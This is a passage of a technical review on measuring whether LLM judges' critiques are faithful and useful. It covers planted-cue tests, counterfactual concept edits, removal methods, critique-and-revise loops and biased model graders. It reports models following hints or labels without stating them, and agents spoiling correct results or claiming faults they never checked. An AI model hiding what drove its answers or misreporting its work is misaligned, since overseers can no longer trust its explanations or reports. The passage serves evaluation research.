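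A critique can also mention something without giving it as a reason, as when a judge writes that it set the date aside. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues addressed this by telling their grader to count a hint as acknowledged only if the explanation used it to support the answer. Mentioning the hinted option or arguing against it did not count.

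### Blind, true, flipped and placebo labels

Tapwal and colleagues compared labelled conditions with one that had no labels:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| True | Labels for a language model's summary and an older program's summary |
| Flipped | The same labels, exchanged |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges with no relevant information |
| Reveal-after | Flipped labels, then the true ones after the first verdict |

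In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so there was little difference in quality for the labels to reflect. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, respectively. Since one summary still carried the older program's label, even the "true" labels were partly false in these experiments.

The researchers call movement of the verdict towards the label outcome anchoring. They measure it against the blind condition:

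outcome anchoring = shift towards the favoured summary / total shift towards either summary or a tie

Without labels, Gemma 2 9B chose the first summary in 540 of 1,000 pairs. With the true labels, which marked the first summary as the language model's, Gemma chose it in all 1,000. Every choice that changed moved towards the label, so outcome anchoring was 1. With the same labels, Mistral 7B went from 550 to 1,000 and Zephyr 7B from 510 to 1,000. Placebo badges raised these three judges' choices of the first summary to between 920 and 1,000.

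The measure is a ratio, so it can make a trivial shift look serious. If only 0.5% of the verdicts change, and all of them move towards the label, the score is 1. Tapwal and colleagues therefore also report the size of the shift.

The paper's results for flipped labels contradict each other. According to the main text, judges using the plain prompt hardly moved towards the flipped label. According to an appendix, the same judges strongly favoured the side that the label indicated, choosing the first summary 750 to 1,000 times. If those counts are right, swapping the labels did not swap the judges' preference, so the judges may have been reacting more to the presence of labels than to their meaning. In the reveal-after condition, the judges changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts when they saw the true labels.

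In rationale anchoring, the explanation moves towards the label. To separate this from outcome anchoring, the researchers looked at pairs where the verdict was the same with and without labels. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured drift, the distance between the explanations given with and without labels, and alignment, the share of explanations closer to a description of the favoured label than of the other one.

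Alignment reached about 0.43 for Mistral and 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B, but was at or below 0.10 for the other three judges. Drift was between 0.75 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the researchers' formula, that would put the two embeddings more than 90 degrees apart, which is surprising for two explanations of the same choice between the same texts. Drift would be weak evidence anyway, because a judge can reword an explanation without changing its reasons. A tester could correct for this by measuring how far explanations drift after a harmless change to the prompt and subtracting that amount.

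Tapwal and colleagues also padded one of the summaries with redundant text, which tests a bias close to the one in the running example. Padding moved 4 to 11 percent of verdicts towards the longer summary, and 30 to 55 percent of the explanations used language that fitted the padding, such as praise for detail. If a judge rewards length but its explanation praises detail, the stated reason sounds legitimate, and a search for the word "length" would miss the bias.

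### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. With padded summaries, this made the problem worse, changing 9 to 14 percent of verdicts. A list of criteria may give the judge more ways to justify a preference it already has.

The other remedy, called Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

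1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, which it can no longer change.
3. The scores are added up to decide which summary is better.

With this procedure, padding changed at most 2 percent of verdicts, and revealing the true labels changed 5 to 22 percent instead of 76 to 85 percent. Part of this stability came from ties. The judges called 82 to 94 percent of pairs ties in the blind condition, but never called a tie with the plain prompt. Calling ties is reasonable for near-identical summaries, but it doesn't show that the procedure still detects real differences.

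Fixing the notes makes the score depend on them, but the judge can still choose what to note for reasons it doesn't give. The judges could see the labels while writing their notes, so a label could have influenced which passages they quoted. Hiding the labels until the scores are final would be safer. All five judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the study gives no confidence intervals, so the size of the benefit for current judges is uncertain.

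### Why planted cues are becoming less useful

A cue test can score an explanation only when the cue changes the verdict. If a judge ignores the cue in 997 of 1,000 cases, its acknowledgement rate is calculated from only three critiques. Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". They argue that cue tests exploit a weakness that disappears as models improve. They also quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic admits that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness.

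One reason for the decline is that a capable model often doesn't need the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that models used complex hints about half as often when the test was restricted to questions they could solve unaided. Their use of simple hints barely changed, so competence can't be the whole explanation. Developers can also train models to resist well-known cues. Luo and colleagues added mild opinions such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options" to 2,000 questions and found only 86 where the hint switched Gemma 4 12B to the suggested answer.

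The decline is uneven, though. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with six kinds of hint. On average, hints changed from 20.2 percent of a model's answers (MiniMax-M2.5) to 44.6 percent (Qwen3.5 27B). All 11 models in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* followed some simple hints without saying so, at rates that differed about tenfold. Judges remain susceptible too. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a claim attributed to a domain expert had the most effect on verdicts, and one attributed to an earlier AI judge had the least. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did.

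Models may also have become more likely to mention the cues they do follow. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that three reasoning models mentioned cues more often than seven models without reasoning training, with large differences between cues.

A model that follows a cue without mentioning it may not have left out any single hidden thought. *Thought Branches* (2025) traced how hints affected written reasoning, sentence by sentence, and found that the bias towards the hinted answer usually built up gradually. The word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30 percent less often when there was a hint. The explanation is still incomplete because it omits something that changed the answer, but the model may not have concealed anything deliberately.

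If a cue changes the verdict and the critique doesn't mention it, that is still good evidence of unfaithfulness. But a judge that passes the test by ignoring the cue may have other reasons it doesn't state. The judge in the running example could ignore every label about authors and dates, yet mark summaries down for being short without saying so.

### Omissions and false citations

The critique "The summary omits the sample size" is unfaithful in two ways. It leaves out the length of the summary, which lowered the score, and it cites the missing sample size, which did not affect it. Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that had no influence.

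Omissions and false citations need different tests. To find an omission, the tester changes something the critique doesn't mention and checks whether the verdict changes. A citation is likely to be false if the tester changes what it mentions and the verdict stays the same. Planted cues are mainly useful for finding omissions. They reveal little about the reasons the judge gave instead, because the test leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

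### Changing the concepts in a text

Matton and colleagues test for both faults by changing one concept in a question at a time. In an example adapted from Turpin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials, and its explanations cited skills, traits and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the candidate who was now a woman in 70 percent of trials, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

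To do this systematically, they had a second model list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and write versions of the question with each concept changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to every version and calculated

effect = average difference between the answers before and after the change

citation rate = share of explanations that credit the concept

faithfulness = correlation between effect and citation rate across the concepts

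They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and has no fixed maximum. The correlation is 1 if explanations cite concepts exactly in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to cite the concepts with the smallest effects.

| Question | Model | Concept | Effect | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
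| Which volunteer is incompetent? | GPT-4o | The two men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
| Which volunteer is incompetent? | GPT-4o | What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| How should a patient be treated? | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| How should a patient be treated? | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

In the question about volunteers, GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Mentioning a social group had apparently made it more cautious, probably because of safety training, but its explanations left this out.

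On 30 questions about social groups, the average faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, scored highest both times, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 percent interval for its 0.75 ran from 0.42 to 1.00, which includes the other two models' scores.

A correlation can also mislead when no concept had much effect. In the question about volunteers, Claude's effects were all 0.03, so there was almost no influence for its explanations to report. It still received a score of 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. A tester should look at the separate effects and citation rates before relying on the combined score.

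For the trial summary, the concepts could include the drug, the dose, the result and the sample size. Because the critique is that the sample size is missing, the tester has to add it instead of removing it. Length needs to be on the list too, but a model asked to list what the summary contains could easily overlook it because it isn't a fact in the summary.

### Removing what the critique didn't cite

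Luo and colleagues turned the test for omissions into a way of correcting them. After a model answers a question and explains its answer, a second model deletes from the question the concepts that the explanation didn't give as reasons. The first model then answers the shortened question in a fresh conversation, and the method returns this second answer with its explanation.

If the second answer differs from the first, something the explanation left out may have mattered. The tester doesn't need to guess in advance what that was. The method replaces the first answer with one that the uncited concepts could not have influenced, but it doesn't make the first explanation faithful.

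On questions with planted hints, this raised the correlation between effects and citations from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5 9B, and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B. A large gain is expected because the method deletes any hint that the explanation doesn't cite. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised the correlations only to 0.48 and 0.57.

The results were weaker on questions about social groups. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma, but only from 0.73 to 0.80 for Qwen3.5 27B and from 0.78 to 0.79 for Qwen3.5 9B, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped. For the 27B model, the number of omitted influences fell from 12 to 6. The 9B model listed different concepts as influences each time it answered, so the method deleted different things on each run and created about as many new omissions as it removed.

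The method can't remove false citations, because it keeps everything the explanation cites. The researchers therefore combined it with an existing technique that splits a question into parts and answers each separately. With the 27B model, this reduced the number of false citations from 25 to 12.

The judge in the running example is harder to test, because nobody can delete a summary's length while keeping its contents, and deleting the uncited facts would make the summary even shorter. If the score then fell, the tester couldn't tell whether the lost facts or the reduced length caused the drop. The tester would have to hold length constant by replacing the deleted facts with neutral text, or test length separately by padding the summary.

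### Critiques that mention everything

The earliest counterfactual tests inserted a word into the input and, if the answer changed, checked whether the explanation contained that word. A model could therefore get a perfect score by repeating its whole input in every explanation.

The remedy is to also count mentions of words that made no difference. In a follow-up to their 2024 study, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*. They recorded whether each inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, and calculated the correlation between the two (the phi coefficient). This measure requires only the model's written output, not its probabilities.

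Suppose a tester makes 100 changes to summaries and gets these results:

| | Critique mentions the change | Critique doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 15 | 5 |
| Verdict stayed the same | 30 | 50 |

The critiques mentioned 75 percent of the changes that mattered, which sounds good, but also 37.5 percent of those that didn't. The correlation is

(15 × 50 − 5 × 30) / √(20 × 80 × 45 × 55) ≈ 0.30

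If the critiques had mentioned all 100 changes, they would have included every change that influenced the verdict, but the correlation would be undefined because the mentions would not vary.

Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and larger models generally scored higher. Half of the models had been trained to follow instructions, while the other half imitated explanations that people had written. Neither half was clearly more faithful. Much of the apparent difference came from length, because longer explanations mentioned more words, whether or not those words mattered.

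A tester can ask the same judge for very concise, ordinary and very comprehensive critiques, and plot how often they mention real influences on the verdict against how often they cite false ones. Merely writing more will raise both rates, but a judge that can identify the reasons for its verdicts should mention more of the real influences at any given rate of false citations.

Deciding what counts as a mention is still difficult. Siegel and colleagues looked for the inserted word or another form of it, so they missed synonyms and wrongly counted statements that the word was irrelevant. They tried having language models decide instead, but early results suggested this would introduce other errors. For a judge's critiques, a person should check a sample of these decisions, especially where the judge may have described length as "depth" or "detail".

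### Unnatural edits, backup reasons and chance

An edit can change the verdict because it makes the input strange. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs, which usually produced odd sentences. They had a model rate how natural the results were and kept only the top 5 percent, because even the top 20 percent contained many unnatural ones. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method of Matton and colleagues to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients.

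When a model writes the edits, its instructions can limit unintended changes. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a prompt designed for pairs of responses that a judge has compared. The editing model must leave a pair alone if the concept already has the desired value, keep any changes small and plausible, and explain exactly what it changed. A tester can also make an equally large edit that should not affect the verdict. If padding a summary raises its score by 2 points but rewording it at the same length leaves the score unchanged, the act of editing probably didn't cause the increase.

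An unchanged score can also mislead. Suppose the judge would give a 2 to any summary that is short or omits the sample size. If a summary has both faults, adding the sample size alone won't raise the score, and neither will lengthening the summary alone. Changing one thing at a time would suggest that neither fault mattered. The tester has to fix both together to see the effect, and should do so before concluding that the critique gave a false reason.

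Random variation in the judge's scores can also look like the effect of an edit. Suppose the judge gives the unaltered summary a 2 in 70 percent of runs and a 3 in the rest. Two batches of ten runs on that same summary would differ in their share of 2s by about 16 percentage points on average. With 50 runs in each batch, the average difference would still be about 7 points. The tester should therefore compare two batches of the unaltered summary first, and credit an edit with an effect only if it changes the scores by more than the difference between those batches.

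Siegel and colleagues avoided this variation by always taking the model's most likely output. That makes each result repeatable, but a judge that gives scores of 2 and 3 almost equal probability can switch between them after any trivial edit. Matton and colleagues kept the random sampling and pooled information across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. Pooling makes an average over many critiques more reliable, but it can obscure an unusual case.

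## Revising with the critique and measuring the change

Grading a critique, predicting from it and editing the input all compare the critique with the verdict it should explain. A tester can also give the critique to a reviser and measure whether the revised text is better than the draft. This resembles how people use critiques, and it directly measures a critique's usefulness, but not its faithfulness.

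### The basic loop

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect drafts and score each one with the outcome measure.
2. Have the judge write a critique of each draft.
3. Give the reviser the task, the draft and the critique, and have it write a revision.
4. Score the revisions in the same way as the drafts.

In the running example, the reviser reads "The summary omits the sample size", finds the number in the trial report and adds it. To measure the change, a clinician could check both summaries against a list of facts that a good summary needs, without knowing which is the revision. The reviser shouldn't see the judge's score, because a score of 2 alone would prompt it to change something, whatever the critique contained.

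The simplest result is

gain = average score of the revisions − average score of the drafts

If each text is either right or wrong, the tester should also report two rates:

fix rate = wrong drafts that became right / all wrong drafts

break rate = right drafts that became wrong / all right drafts

The gain depends on both rates and on how many drafts were right to begin with:

gain = share of drafts wrong × fix rate − share of drafts right × break rate

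Suppose a reviser working from a judge's critiques fixes 30 percent of wrong drafts and breaks 20 percent of right ones. With three different sets of 100 drafts, the results would be:

| Right at first | Fixed | Broken | Right after revision | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 6 | 45 | 15 |
| 60 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 0 |
| 90 | 3 | 18 | 75 | −15 |

When 60 drafts start out right, revision fixes 12 drafts and breaks 12, so the gain is zero. It would also be zero if the reviser ignored every critique. The same judge and reviser appear helpful when fewer drafts start out right and harmful when more do, so gains from studies with different drafts aren't comparable.

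The quality of a trial summary is a matter of degree. If scores run from 1 to 5, the tester can score each text several times, then report the share of summaries whose score rose by at least a point and the share whose score fell by at least a point.

### Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

The fullest published version of this loop is *RealCritic*, a benchmark by Tang, Li and colleagues (2025). An earlier benchmark, CriticBench, counted a critique as good if its verdict on the solution (right or wrong) was correct. But a model can give the correct verdict and still blame the wrong step. To see how often this happens, Tang and Li's team had graduate students assess critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. The verdict was correct in 81.3 percent of the critiques, but about a third of those had poor analysis.

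Tang and colleagues therefore score a critique by whether the correction that follows it reaches the right answer. They call this closed-loop evaluation, a term from control theory, because the correction's result feeds back into the critique's score. Their benchmark has 2,093 questions from five sets of mathematics problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The model reads a question and checks a solution to it step by step. When it finds an error, it stops, explains the error and rewrites the solution from that step onwards.

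In one example, two people each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn and a third takes 24, and the question is how many lawns they can mow together in two hours. The draft rounds 2.5 lawns down to 2 for each of the slower workers and gives a total of 9. The critique is that unfinished lawns count when people work together, and the corrected total is 10.

One model writes the critique and the correction in a single response, so the score measures both its ability to find a fault and its ability to solve the problem. A model could also solve the problem from scratch and then write a critique to match. Tang and colleagues designed a check for this, and people who reviewed a sample of 100 responses found that 98 percent followed the required format. But the prompt includes an instruction to recalculate each step, so a model could follow the format and still get its answer by solving the problem again.

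The researchers tested self-critique, where the model corrects its own solution, and cross-critique, where it corrects a solution from another model. For cross-critique, half the solutions were right and half were wrong.

| Model | First answers right | Right after self-critique | Right after cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
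| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Self-critique lowered the accuracy of five of the six models. The exception was o1-mini, the only one trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average, but the gain came from two sets of questions, ARC and College Math. On the other six sets, its accuracy fell by 2.9 points on average. Its first answers on ARC and College Math had been far worse than the other models'. On ARC, for example, it rose from 68.1 to 87.5 percent, while the others had started between 86.7 and 94.3 percent. Its low first scores may have been due to something other than poor reasoning, such as the format of its answers.

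The largest losses were on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, GPQA and MMLU-STEM. Qwen2.5 72B Math fell from 86.3 to 50.7 percent on MMLU-STEM but lost at most 1.5 points on any other set. Tang and colleagues attribute such losses to the specialised knowledge these questions require. That doesn't explain why a model that answered 86.3 percent of the MMLU-STEM questions correctly then rejected so many of its own right answers. The prompt described every question as a math problem and every draft as a student's solution, which may have confused the models.

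Self-critique did little good because, with most models, it turned fewer than 5 percent of answers from wrong to right and often turned more than 10 percent from right to wrong. These percentages appear to be shares of all the questions, so they understate how often the models fixed their errors. On ARC, o1-mini's fixes came to 25.9 percent of all questions, and 31.9 percent of its first answers had been wrong, so it fixed about four-fifths of its errors.

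In cross-critique, 50 percent of the solutions were right at the start, and every model raised that share, by between 5.1 and 15.6 points. This comparison makes the critiques look more useful than they were, because four of the six models were right more often when they answered by themselves. GPT-4o was right 55.1 percent of the time when it corrected another model's solution and 58.6 percent when it answered by itself. Both Qwen models also did better by themselves, as did Llama, by a very small margin. To make the solutions hard to judge, the researchers took wrong ones from the strongest model that had failed on a question and right ones from the weakest model that had succeeded.

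Another test used only wrong solutions. Three models corrected between 37.5 and 41.5 percent of them on average, but fewer than 20 percent of the wrong solutions to Olympiad problems. This kind of test measures only the fix rate, so a model that treated every draft as wrong would score no lower.

Tang and colleagues also repeated the critique over several rounds. Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 72B Math got steadily worse, Qwen2.5 72B stayed about the same, and o1-mini kept its gains. They opened each new round by asking the model whether it was sure its critique was correct and demanding a sincere reanalysis. Some of the decline may come from models giving way to that pressure, so a tester using several rounds should word the request neutrally.

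All six models date from 2024. Nearly all current models reason before they answer, so o1-mini's results are probably the best guide to how they would do.

### Changing the critic and keeping the reviser

If one model writes the critiques and another writes the revisions, the tester can change the critic and keep the reviser, so that differences in the outcome come from the critiques. In an early example, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023, *CRITIQUELLM*) had ChatGPT answer questions from a Chinese benchmark and then revise its answers using critiques from three models. GPT-4 scored the results on a ten-point scale. The original answers averaged 6.385. Critiques from GPT-4 raised the average to 6.545, and critiques from a small model that the researchers had trained raised it to 6.530. ChatGPT's own critiques lowered it to 6.300.

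These differences are small, and Ke and colleagues give no margin of error. The results for separate subjects are more informative. On logical reasoning, critiques from all three models made the answers worse, and GPT-4's did the most harm, lowering the average score from 5.318 to 4.455. This happened even though GPT-4 also scored the answers and may have favoured revisions that followed its own advice. When the researchers examined their own model's failures on reasoning tasks, they found that its critiques had been misleading.

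*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares its new judge with an older one, RISE-Judge, by giving critiques from each to three revisers. The table shows average scores out of 100 on three chat benchmarks.

| Reviser | Original answers | With RISE-Judge's critiques | With CompassJudger-2's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.35 | 35.52 | 38.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.34 | 48.16 | 52.30 |
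| InternLM3 8B | 58.57 | 56.92 | 59.54 |

RISE-Judge's critiques made two of the three revisers perform worse. It had scored 88.2 percent on RewardBench, a common test of whether judges choose the better of two answers, which was close to CompassJudger-2's 91.0 percent. A good score for choosing answers therefore doesn't guarantee useful critiques, although RISE-Judge did much worse on a harder test of the same kind.

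CompassJudger-2 also wrote better answers than RISE-Judge, scoring 53.5 against 36.0 on one of the three chat benchmarks. If a critic can write a better answer than the reviser, it can put parts of that answer into its critique. The critique is then useful, but the gain depends on the critic's knowledge of the subject as well as on how well it judges the draft.

*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a small Qwen model wrote instructions for calling software tools, then revised them after reading a critique. With critiques from a model trained to critique, accuracy on 823 tasks was 11.4 points higher than with no critic. Critiques from the same model before that training raised accuracy by 9.4 points, so the training added 2 points. It also cut the critic's average output from 3,211 to 1,111 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model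 reads and writes.

The critic in that study reasoned at length before answering and the reviser did not, so part of the 9.4 points may come from the extra reasoning about the task. Any test of a new critic should include an ordinary model in the same role and measure how much the reviser improves with no critique.

### Choosing the reviser

A strong reviser may fix the draft without help. If it would have noticed the missing sample size anyway, the critique gets credit for an improvement it didn't cause. A weak reviser may be unable to use good advice, so a useful critique will look useless. Ke and colleagues ran into both problems, because strong models had little left to improve and weak ones didn't follow the critiques well.

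In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic. They had Gemini 3 Flash write four flawed versions of each answer, planting an error in each version by reversing a cause and its effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping one name or number for another, or inverting a logical condition. Gemini also wrote short messages, in the style of an impatient user, that explained how to fix the errors. Two revisers then tried to improve the 2,000 flawed answers, with and without these messages.

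Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3 percent of the errors without feedback and 95.6 percent with it. Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, fixed 49.2 percent without feedback and 80.8 percent with it. (Another passage of the paper gives 42.7 and 77.9 percent.) Qwen's gain was about three times as large in percentage points, but Gemini had fewer errors left to fix. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain makes revisers of different strengths easier to compare, as it does for predictors. By this measure, feedback reduced unfixed errors by 68 percent for Gemini and 62 percent for Qwen.

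Qwen3 8B left about one in five errors uncorrected even when it had all the information needed to correct them. *Feedback Friction* (2025) examines why models resist correct feedback and rules out three likely explanations: the model's confidence in its answer, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly, and the cause remains unknown.

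Before testing any judge, a tester can measure how often the reviser fails to fix errors that a correct critique points out. The tester plants known errors in a few dozen drafts, writes a correct critique of each, and counts how many errors the reviser fixes with and without the critiques. If it fixes 80 percent with them and 50 percent without, a judge's critiques should produce a fix rate between the two. A low rate is then evidence of a problem with the judge's critiques rather than with the reviser.

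The amount of detail in a critique matters more to a weak reviser. Qwen3 8B's fix rate rose by 10.3 points when the feedback said only that the answer was wrong, by 16.7 points when it named the problem, and by 31.6 points when it gave the solution. The critique "The summary omits the sample size" names a problem without giving the solution. A reviser with the trial report can easily look up the number, but without the report it might invent one.

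### Revisers that wrote the draft themselves

In many loops, the model that wrote the draft also revises it. Because models tend to favour their own text, the model that wrote a draft might resist corrections that another model would accept. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. Four mid-range models wrote drafts that broke one of these instructions. For each draft, the researchers found a small edit and used the program to check that it fixed the fault and broke no other instruction. They then asked the model that wrote the draft, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit, and asked a different model the same question in a new conversation.

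Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3 percent of the correct edits to their own writing, while other models rejected 20.4 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the model that wrote the draft to 2.7 points more, so the results show no sign that models defended their own work. The comparison is rough because each model was compared with one from another family, and some of those were much stricter than others. Guey and Bougault caution that they could have missed effects smaller than about 13 points, and that models may be more protective of their style or arguments than of capital letters.

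For someone designing a loop, the overall rejection rate matters more than the difference between the groups. Both groups rejected between a sixth and a fifth of edits that a program had verified. If a reviser may decline advice, the tester should record when it does, because otherwise a rejected critique looks the same as one the reviser followed without success.

Authors rejected an edit in 39 cases, and in 38 of them they said the edit was inadequate or damaged something else. One objected that adding a required name spoiled the rhyme scheme of a limerick. Some of these objections may have been right, since the program checked only the literal instructions.

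The number of suggestions shown at once also affects how many a model accepts. In a first pilot, the models saw several edits at once and accepted only about 44 percent of the good ones. For roughly half of the rejections, they said that another edit already covered the point. When a second pilot showed one edit per draft, acceptance rose to 84 percent. A tester who wants to know which part of a critique helped should therefore give the reviser one point at a time.

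### Tests and answer keys as outcome measures

Tests and answer keys are the most direct outcome measures because they don't depend on how a revision reads, but they can be wrong or fail to run. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found both faults when repeating Jin and Chen's study of code review with six newer models. On the largest of the three original sets of programs, the checking code defined tests for each program but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the tests properly, none of the buggy programs passed.

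Some of the programs labelled correct also had faults. After checking the labels against the strongest public tests available, Farrag still found 79 programs that passed those tests but failed on some valid input. Reviewers had often been right to reject them. In 64 cases, a reviewer's edit and the program labelled correct gave different results on a valid input. The edit's result matched the written requirements in 57 of these cases, and the original program's result matched them in two.

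A tester can catch the first kind of fault by running the outcome measure on drafts known to be bad and checking that they fail. The second kind is harder to catch. When revisions fail the test, or change drafts marked right in the key, a person should check a sample of these cases before they are counted as damage.

### Model graders that prefer polish

Most summaries and essays have no answer key, so testers often have another model compare the draft with the revision, or compare two revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that such comparisons can miss a real improvement. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare revisions made with and without feedback. For the answers with planted errors, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revisions without feedback 37.8 percent of the time and those with feedback 27.2 percent, and called the rest ties. Yet the revisions with feedback had fixed more of the errors.

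If both revisions fixed the error, a judge can reasonably prefer the one written without feedback. The researchers therefore looked only at pairs where the revision written with feedback fixed the error and the one written without it did not.

| Drafts | Reviser | Pairs | Judge preferred the fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3 8B | 574 | 80.8% |
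| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3 8B | 274 | 54.0% |

The figures for real conversations are less certain. A model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed well with people's on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (kappa 0.24).

Undetectable errors can't account for all of the roughly 93 failures among Gemini 3 Flash's 205 pairs. When the researchers showed the judge each original answer beside the version with the planted error, it preferred the original in 97 to 99 percent of cases. That comparison was probably easier because the two answers were otherwise almost identical. Two independent revisions differ in many ways, so the judge has to weigh one corrected detail against everything else.

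Style seems to account for much of what else influences the judge's preferences. Revisers made relatively more changes to tone, concision and formatting without feedback, and more to facts, logic and completeness with it. The researchers also took revisions that had missed the error and revised them again, with or without feedback. The judge tended to prefer the versions revised twice without feedback. In the 123 pairs where only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred that version 34.2 percent of the time. The evidence for a bias towards style is indirect, because the researchers didn't vary style while holding content fixed.

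A grader is also more likely to miss errors that it couldn't have fixed without help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. Gemini chose the fixed text 87.7 percent of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72.2 percent of the time when it had needed feedback. This makes critiques harder to test, because they are most valuable for faults that a reviser can't find alone.

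To remedy this, the tester can tell the grader what the fault was and ask whether the revision corrected it, rather than asking which summary is better. The tester can ask separately whether the revision introduced any new fault. The tester should check a sample of the grader's answers against people's, as the researchers did, but should not expect people to settle overall comparisons of long texts, which two annotators found extremely difficult.

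Measuring the change with the original judge lets that judge's biases affect the result, though it saves setting up another measure. In the running example, the judge may give the longer revision a higher score even if the reviser got the sample size wrong. If the judge, the reviser and the writer are the same model, a preference for its own text can raise the score further. Guey and Bougault cite earlier work which found that repeated self-revision amplifies this preference.

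### Damage to drafts that were already right

An unnecessary criticism can lead a reviser to spoil a good draft. Farrag measured this by having six models review 1,036 short Python and Java programs and running the edits they proposed. One of the several prompts asked for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program. When a model rightly rejected a buggy program, its correction passed the tests 93.1 percent of the time, and 85.1 percent of the time on the two sets with the most thorough tests.

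The reviewers also proposed 406 edits to programs labelled correct. Of these edits, 71 (17.5 percent) failed the tests or didn't run. After Farrag removed the programs that turned out to be defective, the failure rate rose to 28.9 percent, but only 121 edits remained, and the 95 percent interval runs from 14.1 to 43.7 percent.

How much this matters depends on how often reviewers reject correct code. In Jin and Chen's study, the prompt that asked for an explanation and a correction raised the rate of wrong rejections by an average of 18.8 percentage points. With the newer models, the increase was 5.4 points, which fell to 2.2 after Farrag corrected the labels. With the corrected labels, the reviewers rejected 5.9 percent of correct programs under that prompt.

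At these rates, if ten programs in 100 had bugs, a team that applied every proposed edit without testing it would repair about nine of them and break one or two others. If only one program in 100 had a bug, the edits would repair it nine times out of ten but still break one or two others, so the code would end up slightly worse. The break-even point is about two buggy programs in 100. A loop tested on mostly wrong drafts can therefore look very effective and still do harm in ordinary use, where most drafts may be fine.

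This kind of damage also occurs outside code review. Farrag cites a 2026 study in which AI agents doing six kinds of work were told that results verified as correct were faulty, and then damaged those results. One possible cause is that assistants tend to accept the premise of a request. A reviser given a critique and told to improve the draft has little reason to conclude that the draft is already right.

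The test set should therefore include a realistic share of good drafts, and both the judge and the reviser should have the option of leaving a draft alone. Limiting what the reviser may change also helps. If the reviser is told to correct only the fault identified in the critique, comparing the draft with the revision will show any other changes. In the running example, if the reviser adds the sample size and also lengthens every sentence, it is impossible to tell which change improved the summary.

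A good revision doesn't prove that the critique was true. Farrag also gave 300 of the reviews to a coding agent that could run programs. The agent ran commands in 171 of them, and in 168 of those it ran only its own replacement for the program under review. A passing result showed that the new program worked, but not that the old one had the fault the agent reported, and 26 of the programs it rejected were labelled correct. Running the same tests on the draft and the revision would have exposed many of these mistakes.

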